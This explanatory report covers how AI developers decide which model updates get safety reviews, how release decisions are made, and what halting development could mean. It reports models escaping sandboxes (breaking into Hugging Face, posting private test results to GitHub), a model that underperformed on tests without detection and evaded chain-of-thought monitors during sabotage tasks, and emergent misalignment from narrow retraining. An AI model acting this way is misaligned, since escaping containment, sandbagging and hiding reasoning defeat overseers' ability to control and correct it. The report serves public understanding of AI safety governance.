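# How AI companies approve updates to deployed models, and whether development should halt until safety is shown

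## What changes when a deployed AI model is updated

A large language model is a computer system that produces text, program code or commands to other software by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep changing their models after releasing them. They release some changes as a new version with a new name, and many others under a name that customers already use. An update is any change to a deployed AI system that can alter its behaviour. The company that makes an update usually also decides whether it is safe enough to release. Critics of this arrangement have proposed that development stop until companies can show that their models are safe. Both the companies' rules and the critics' proposal depend on how developers build and deliver these models, which differs from ordinary software in several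 ways.

### How developers make and serve a model

Developers build a model in two broad phases. In the first, pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training software compares these probabilities with the text's next word or fragment, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct one would have received a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

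Post-training turns a pretrained network into a usable model. Developers train the network further on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduced one such model, GPT-5-Codex, in September 2025. It is a version of the general model GPT-5 that OpenAI trained this way on real coding tasks, so that it would write code in the style human programmers prefer and rerun tests until they passed.

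The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent AI progress to techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and that its safety tests had to speed up to match.

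Most customers send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay on the company's servers. The system also includes other software, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists three parts of it: a router that directs each request, safety classifiers that check for misuse, and sampling logic that picks words from the model's probabilities. Because customers share these servers, the company can change the system for all of them at once, without anyone installing anything.

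### What a company can change after launch

Retraining is the deepest kind of update. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, a quick-response model in ChatGPT, to detect signs of emotional distress more accurately, and left its name unchanged. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, because it had made the model excessively flattering, also kept the model's existing name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list similar updates to the Instant models in February, March and May 2026. OpenAI described the effects of these updates (a more measured tone, fewer teaser phrases, fewer bullet points) but not what it had altered, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the models' weights or their instructions.

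Instructions are much easier to change. In January 2026, OpenAI rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt, the standing text it places before every conversation, to make the model's default personality more conversational. OpenAI also periodically adjusts how long its reasoning models spend working through intermediate steps before they answer. On 10 January 2026, it shortened this time for two GPT-5.2 Thinking settings. It also shortened a third setting, Extended, by mistake, so people who chose it got less reasoning until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

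Sometimes a company replaces the whole model behind a conversation. OpenAI's router can pass sensitive parts of a chat to a different model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on a newer model.

Tools are outside functions that a model can call, such as web search, file analysis or running code. In May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for writing and coding, from its GPT-5.5 models. Adding tools matters more for safety than removing them, because a model that could only describe an attack on a website can attempt one once it has internet access and a place to run code, even though its weights have not changed.

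Developers update filters often because attackers change their methods. In October 2024, Anthropic (2023) added to its safety policy tracking page a plan for classifiers that scan requests and answers in real time. Staff would regularly retrain the classifiers on newly discovered attacks. If they could not patch a hole immediately, they would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce its limits. Such updates are meant to be fast, so they fit poorly with any rule that requires a long review before every change.

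Access rules determine who gets which version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company set up two tiers in August 2026, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders doing authorised security work. Anthropic's 2024 plan likewise allowed adjusted safeguards for vetted partners. The same weights can therefore pose quite different risks, depending on who gets access and on what terms.

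### Why a small change in training can spread

Many of a language model's weights contribute to answers on unrelated subjects, so training meant to change its tone, for example, can also change its medical advice. In ordinary software, a programmer edits particular lines and can trace which other parts of the program use them. Patches still break things, but the programmer can usually find the cause by reading the code.

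Research on emergent misalignment shows that training a model on a narrow task can produce harmful behaviour far outside that task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o only on insecure code. When asked about matters unrelated to programming, the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humanity. The broad effect largely disappeared when the experimenters presented the same code as material for a security course, so the result depended on the apparent purpose of the examples as well as the flaws in the code.

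Domingues and colleagues repeated the exercise under tighter controls. They retrained eight models on thirteen datasets and compared each model before and after on 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They discarded test items on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on identical prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no broad misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour often differed sharply in which behaviours had worsened, so a tester who tracks only the overall rate can miss a behaviour that got worse. They trained each model only once per dataset, so some of the results could be due to chance.

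Researchers still dispute the cause. One account is that training strengthens a "persona", a pattern of bad character already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by locating such a pattern in the model's internal activity before any retraining. Suppressing the pattern throughout retraining cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the pattern causes misalignment, but it comes from only one model. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open and list rival accounts that stress the intent implied by the data or properties of the training process. The side effects also seem partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that they vary across test questions, and that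 a model's internal activity on a question before retraining could predict its score on that question afterwards.

Most of these experimenters chose data to cause trouble, and the models trained on good answers stayed well behaved, so the results do not show that every adjustment of tone makes a model dangerous. They do show that an ordinary update can affect behavior outside the subject of its training data, so a company cannot tell from the data alone where to look for problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, and that the company relies instead on more limited tests and observations, which can miss rare failures.

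### Fixed versions and moving names

Businesses that build products on a model call it by name from their own software. Some names refer to a fixed version, or snapshot, and keep the same weights for as long as the name exists. Others are pointers that the company can redirect to a newer snapshot. In late 2023, "gpt-3.5-turbo" referred to a snapshot from June of that year. The forum post *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's documentation, which gave 11 December as the date when the name would refer to a newer one. Software that used this name would get a different model that day without any change to its own code.

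Similar model names can differ in whether they refer to a fixed version. "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two. Anthropic has also offered names ending in "-latest", which, according to its 2025 documentation, typically switched to a new model within a week of its release.

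In a 2023 blog post, quoted by a developer in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI said it offers fixed versions because a new version may do worse at some tasks even when most measures improve. Staying on a fixed version protects customers from such declines, but it also keeps any flaws in that version running. A name that moves to newer versions spreads repairs and defects equally fast. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but it warns that changes to routers, classifiers and sampling still occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. People who use ChatGPT directly cannot tell from a name like "GPT-5.5 Instant" whether they are using the version from before or after the May 2026 update.

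### Hosted models and published weights

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw it. OpenAI classes the models it offers to developers as active, deprecated (still working but with a retirement date) or shut down (no longer accepting requests). In June 2025 it began withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deployment, when automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. Withdrawal can also be partial. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it made no change at that time for developers who used the model through their own software.

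A company that publishes a model's weights loses control over the copies people download. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to run and customise on their own machines. A developer who later discovers a flaw in such a model can publish a better one and ask people to switch, but it cannot delete the copies or make their owners keep a filter in place. Owners can also retrain the weights, as Domingues and colleagues did with all eight of their models. Earlier studies they cite found that a small amount of additional training, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's refusals. Safeguards that depend on the company's servers don't protect published weights, so safety depends far more on the check before release.

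### Three stages, and the frameworks that govern them

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages that a model passes through, defined by who uses it and where. In research, developers train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, or release, people and organisations outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

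The middle stage is easy to overlook because the public never sees it. By then, staff can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal access to an unreleased model built for long tasks. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the model had been told to keep its test results private but broke through to the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its existing tests had not captured such failures, and it built new tests from them before restoring limited access.

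Models can harm outsiders even earlier, during testing. The same month, OpenAI reported that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. Writing in Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the episode to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board.

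In 2023, companies began to publish safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks of this kind. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December (OpenAI, 2025). A framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it must do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires adequate safeguards before deployment once a model reaches a "High" level of ability, and also during development once it reaches a "Critical" level. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among their shared features.

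### Four meanings of "halt"

"Halt" can refer to stoppages of very different size, and a company that has stopped one activity may be carrying on with the rest.

1. Withholding one release. The company keeps a model from the public, while staff may still use it and other training may continue. OpenAI did this in 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it needed more time to meet its safety standards.
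2. Stopping one training run. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tightened security, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. Deployed models stay in service during a stop of this kind.
3. Stopping a company's frontier work. On 20 September 2026 a model in training exploited a network configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic's six-week delay to the pre-training of new frontier models was narrower, because it covered only one phase of the work. Anthropic said it had decided on the delay independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report.
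4. Stopping the industry's frontier work. Every leading developer would have to stop, whether by agreement or under law. The standards that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in late 2026 ask for less: each company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set limit of capability, and could then go on. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

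## Which updates trigger a safety review

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide how to treat an update by applying a general rule about which models their safety frameworks cover. Neither framework lists which updates get a full review, a light check or no check. OpenAI's rule depends on how dangerous the updated system might be. Anthropic's rule used to depend on how much a model had grown, but since February 2026 the company has relied mostly on a schedule.

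### OpenAI's scope rule

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the resulting risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the protections against a given danger and the evidence that they work. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that accelerates AI research. The framework gives four examples of deployments that qualify:

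- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself, using tools) that substantially extends what AI can do, including major ones that only staff use
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, letting customers retrain it or adding major features, if the change makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable
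- an incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one), that turns out to be significantly more capable than expected

A deployment that qualifies goes through automated tests, after which the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, can ask for a deeper investigation. The group also decides whether a deployment qualifies when this is unclear. The framework requires no tests for an update that doesn't qualify. According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe its capability has risen significantly.

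The clause on unexpected gains is partly circular, because the most reliable way to discover one is to run the tests that the clause is supposed to trigger. For the clause to apply, someone has to notice the gain some other way, or OpenAI has to test updates that the framework doesn't require it to test.

The exception for existing Safeguards Reports also leaves a wide gap. In biology, a model reaches High when it can meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon, and it can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Once OpenAI has a report covering High, an incremental update can make a model considerably more useful to a novice without approaching a threshold the report doesn't cover. This matters if the old safeguards work less well on the stronger model.

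The rule does not cover many of an update's possible side effects. The framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An update that leads a model to flatter its users or give worse medical advice would rarely cause harm on that scale. OpenAI says its other safety measures address lesser harms.

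This text dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the text after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI now also assesses, at each of the three stages from research to public release, whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, so unchanged weights can need a new review before more people use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The check would then come before the training that produces an update, but OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

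### From growth to the calendar at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy formerly used numerical thresholds to decide when a comprehensive assessment was due. Under the October 2024 version, the company carried one out after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency, so doubling both produces a fourfold rise. The six-month limit covered post-training, which can add ability with little extra computing power.

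The fourfold trigger made most sense when combined with the sixfold buffer that Anthropic's first policy required in 2023. The buffer was a margin between the tested model and the dangerous level of ability. If a model passed with the whole margin intact, a further fourfold increase would still leave it short of that level when the next test was due. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict such margins with its techniques. It dropped the buffer requirement but kept the fourfold trigger, which then had much less justification.

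Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the whole arrangement in February. The main reason it gives is that a company that stops to add protections while its rivals continue may leave the world less safe. It also says that Anthropic could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a risk threshold. That is a reason to distrust fixed numerical triggers in general, but the policy gives no separate reason for abandoning this one.

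Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described, either by sabotaging important work or by automating research. Reports always include models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

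Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may already be using the model by then.

If an ordinary update makes a model only slightly more capable, Anthropic can wait until its next Risk Report to publish an analysis of it. The wait would be about seven months if Anthropic released the update the day after one report's coverage date, published that report 30 days later, and took the full six months to publish the next. Anthropic may well test the update before release and describe the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. But the Risk Report rules do not require it to publish an analysis before each release.

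### How small steps add up

Any rule that depends on a "significant" increase needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the size of the increase. Suppose a company must carry out a full review after a fourfold rise in effective compute, and it releases four updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the model before it. No update triggers a review if each is compared with its predecessor, but the fourth does if it is compared with the original model, because it has about five times the effective compute.

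| Update | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last fully reviewed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 2 | 1.5x | 2.25x |
| 3 | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| 4 | 1.5x | 5.1x |

If the company compares each update with the previous release, it never has to review anything, however many updates it makes. Comparing each one with the last fully reviewed model would put the fourth update over the fourfold limit and require a review. With smaller steps of 1.1 times per update, the fifteenth would pass the limit. Anthropic's summary of its 2024 rule gives the fourfold figure but doesn't specify which model the company used as the baseline.

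Safety scores can drift in the same way. If a model responds correctly to 98% of the dangerous requests in a test, and a rule allows each update to lower that score by up to one percentage point, ten updates can bring it down to 88% without breaking the rule. The model would then mishandle 120 of every 1,000 dangerous requests instead of 20.

Chance makes the one-point losses hard to see. If the test has 500 questions and the company draws a fresh set each time, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two scores near 98% by about one point. A tester who compares neighbouring versions can reasonably attribute each loss to chance. The ten-point fall from the original model is more than six times the corresponding margin of error, so a tester who compared the latest version with the original would notice it. A company could prevent the drift by limiting the total loss since the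 last full review. With a limit of two points, the third update would fail.

Both companies already use fixed baselines for some assessments. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and defines its High threshold for AI research relative to how its researchers worked in 2024. A series of small updates therefore can't shift these thresholds. It can only affect the decision to test, because the clause on unexpected gains doesn't specify which model to measure them from. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the relevant capability threshold.

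Anthropic's general rule has moved in the other direction. In February it compared a new public model with those in the most recent Risk Report, which stayed the same for months. By July it was comparing the model with every model whose risks it had analysed publicly, including in system cards. If each release has a system card covering these risks, the baseline moves up every time, and a series of modest improvements may never count as significant. That is tolerable if the system cards are thorough, because each improvement has then been analysed. If they are brief, the regular Risk Report becomes the main safeguard against small improvements adding up to a large change without adequate analysis.

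A fixed starting point also has a drawback. Two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same test, and Anthropic said in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed frequently. A company that improves its tests therefore has to keep the old model available and run the new tests on it.

### Changes that involve no training

A trigger based on training compute isn't set off when a company rewrites a model's instructions, connects it to new tools, gives it longer to think or offers it to more people. Other measures of the model itself have similar gaps. OpenAI would base its proposed industry-wide capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model given longer to think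 could become much better at planning a cyberattack without any change in its perplexity.

The scope rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework handles these changes better because it applies to deployments regardless of computing power. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, does depend on compute thresholds in law. The Preparedness Framework's other advantage is that OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds (programs that help a model plan and use tools). If a review has already covered the longest thinking time, a later update that gives customers that much time adds nothing untested.

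A model could pass a safety review in January and become considerably more dangerous by June because somebody had written better software around it, without any update that would obviously require another review. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it sets no date for doing so.

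Wider access should count as a changed condition of use. OpenAI recognises restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard, and does this with its Daybreak tiers for security work. If it opened such a tier to everyone, the weights would stay the same, but a Safeguards Report that relied on users being trustworthy would no longer apply.

It is less clear whether a change to a model's instructions triggers a review. Instructions don't appear in OpenAI's four examples or in Anthropic's rules on separate analyses, and a change of tone is unlikely to bring a model near a weapons threshold. But instructions can also work as a safeguard, and an edit might weaken one. Anthropic commits to keeping its protections consistent with its latest Risk Report, or else tracking noteworthy changes and disclosing them, generally in the next report. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that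 lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Staff can therefore repair a filter within hours, but outsiders may not learn of a weakened filter until months later.

### Whether lighter checks are enough

The companies give practical reasons for lighter checks. OpenAI uses automated tests to keep up with its frequent releases, and occasional deeper investigations to confirm that those tests still work. Anthropic found that assessing models every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

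Anthropic's experience partly supports this argument. It finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams needed longer to draw out the model's full abilities. Some of its evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look weaker than it is, although Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A rushed full review can therefore give false reassurance, which is a reason to do fewer full reviews and take the time to do them properly.

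Frequent releases are a reason to run automated tests between full reviews. Because these tests are easy to repeat, frequent releases are a poor reason to exempt any retrained model from them. Yet OpenAI's framework requires them only for deployments within its scope.

The automated tests measure danger only indirectly, and OpenAI decides in advance what score suggests that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI notes that a high score doesn't prove the model is dangerous, and a low score can be the result of a poor test. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Later updates can then keep the stronger safeguards without a new argument about capability, which is probably the best defence of a light check.

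It is a weaker defence when the problem is a model's behaviour. The experiments on emergent misalignment found harmful behaviour in subjects far from the training data, and tests of skill in biology or hacking would not measure most of it. OpenAI now also evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring also lets the company find some failures after release, but it takes a lot of computing power. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20%.

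A company could test the argument for light checks by fully reviewing a random sample of the updates that had received only automated tests and counting the serious problems those tests had missed. OpenAI could use its deeper investigations for this if it chose some of them at random. At present, its Safety Advisory Group requests them when it wants more evidence, so they are likely to concentrate on models that already look worrying and reveal little about the updates that passed without concern.

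## How companies decide whether a model may advance or be released

For a model covered by its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must decide how dangerous the model's abilities are and whether its safeguards are good enough. Staff present the evidence in two written reports, the Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. Other large developers follow broadly similar steps, but differ in how much influence they give people outside management.

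### From test scores to a danger level

Companies start with automated tests. To test for biological weapons risk, OpenAI has specialists write questions on five stages of making and using a weapon, from the initial idea to the weapon's release. Some questions cover practical matters, such as what to do when a laboratory procedure fails. Other tests check whether the model can use relevant tools itself, for example to order materials online.

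Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group then considers the scores and the quality of the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If there isn't enough evidence, the group can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve a study in a biology laboratory or outside experts trying to misuse the model.

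Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at Critical creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help |
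| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

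The level determines what OpenAI must do and when. A model at High in biology or cybersecurity needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model at High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. A model at High in AI research needs only the security controls. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

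### The Safeguards Report

Once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, staff list the plausible ways the deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose protections, decide how to measure them and set the result that counts as good enough. The Safeguards Report contains the evidence on these protections, an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limitations.

OpenAI considers harm by malicious users separately from harm the model might cause by itself. To show that malicious users can't cause a disaster with the model, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To show that the model won't cause a disaster by itself, OpenAI can argue that the model can't act alone for long enough, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, or that oversight and restricted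 permissions would stop it.

OpenAI used to test safeguards by switching them on and rerunning the capability tests, but it abandoned this method in 2025 as flawed. A model that refused every test question would have looked harmless, even if an attacker could get an answer by rewording the question.

Safeguards can carry over from one deployment to the next, and OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. Reusing them makes frequent updates practical, but an error in one report can affect every later model that relies on that report.

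### Who has the last word at OpenAI

After reading both reports, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of use. Under the framework, the group should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its opinion.

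The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports, review decisions and, where necessary, reverse them. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a release. Employees, who have less power, can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations.

### What each stage relies on

This procedure from April 2025 focuses on what a model can do and on the moment of deployment. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put much more emphasis on how a model behaves and on the stages before release. Its November 2026 account of the three stages explains which protections matter most at each.

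During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it is less certain at that stage of the model's alignment, meaning how dependably the model acts as its developers intend. It trains frontier models in restricted environments on virtual machines, without live internet access, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from outside networks. It has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that staff can find weaknesses before a model in training does. OpenAI also tracks signs of misbehaviour during training and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify a run.

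Containment becomes less useful once staff put a model to work, because the model needs access to real systems. IT之家 reported that OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, on limits built into the surrounding system and on live monitoring, particularly for attempts to get round restrictions or send data to unauthorised destinations. For Astra, OpenAI introduced what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use. Such a check addresses a weakness in the older procedure, in which the main decision came after staff might already have used the model for months.

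External deployment again depends heavily on alignment and system-level controls, but there are far more users and the company has less control over what they ask the model to do. OpenAI wrote in its November account that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about each stage and that the board committee may oversee them, so it is unclear which decisions reach either body.

OpenAI announced a rewritten framework that was supposed to bring all this together on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning do not fill the gap, because they do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Meanwhile, OpenAI still uses the old levels. In November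 it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, to vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the text before leadership adopts them. The delay matters because OpenAI can skip this review when it revises a practice that it has described only in a blog post.

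### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the same matters as OpenAI's two internal reports, but Anthropic publishes them on a schedule. They give outsiders a fuller view of the company's reasoning, although a model may already be in use when its analysis appears.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the final decision on deployment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company, but the 2024 policy did not let it veto a release.

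The February 2026 policy added external review of Risk Reports in certain circumstances. Reviewers see a version with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of Anthropic's reasoning. At the time, Anthropic said its current models did not yet require this review. In September, the company pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees.

The other three companies' frameworks also leave the decision to management. Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the company's "critical capability levels", and before large-scale internal use of models that are advanced enough at AI research. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more protections. A model that Meta rates "high"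 stays inside the company, and one rated "critical" should not be developed further.

xAI relied more on numerical limits in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological weapons, and lie in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check fixed numbers more easily than a committee's judgement, but a limit that permits a model to lie almost half the time offers little reassurance.

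| Company | What it tests | Who decides | Who can overrule | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons, hacking, AI research; alignment | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | System cards for major releases, with possible redactions |
| Anthropic | Dangerous abilities, risk of sabotage, strength of protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | The board, whose majority the Trust can choose | Risk Reports every three to six months; system cards |
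| Google DeepMind (2025) | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Internal governance bodies | No independent body named | Model cards; separate safety reports for some models |
| Meta (2025) | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | A leadership team | No independent body named | Model cards and research papers |
| xAI (2025) | Help with weapons and hacking, honesty | Management, with a named owner for each risk | No independent body named | Model cards |

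METR lists internal and external oversight among the elements that such policies share. As the table shows, this oversight can vary widely. It may be a board committee with the power to reverse decisions, including the chief executive's, or a manager who is responsible for a particular risk but cannot overrule the chief executive.

### GPT-6 Astra: rated Critical and released

OpenAI first applied its rules for the Critical level to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

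On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. While taking it, Astra also found two flaws nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

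Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence of unusual ability, though narrower than the definition of Critical, which refers to "many" hardened systems or entirely new attack strategies. OpenAI had to extrapolate from a few targets and chose the more cautious rating.

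The case for releasing Astra rested on its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and account monitoring to stop much of what Astra didn't refuse.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulation and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The improvement is large, but it doesn't establish that Astra never behaves this way. If Astra had made no attempts in 100 such tests, for example, a true rate of about 3% would still be plausible.

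Astra was, however, better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

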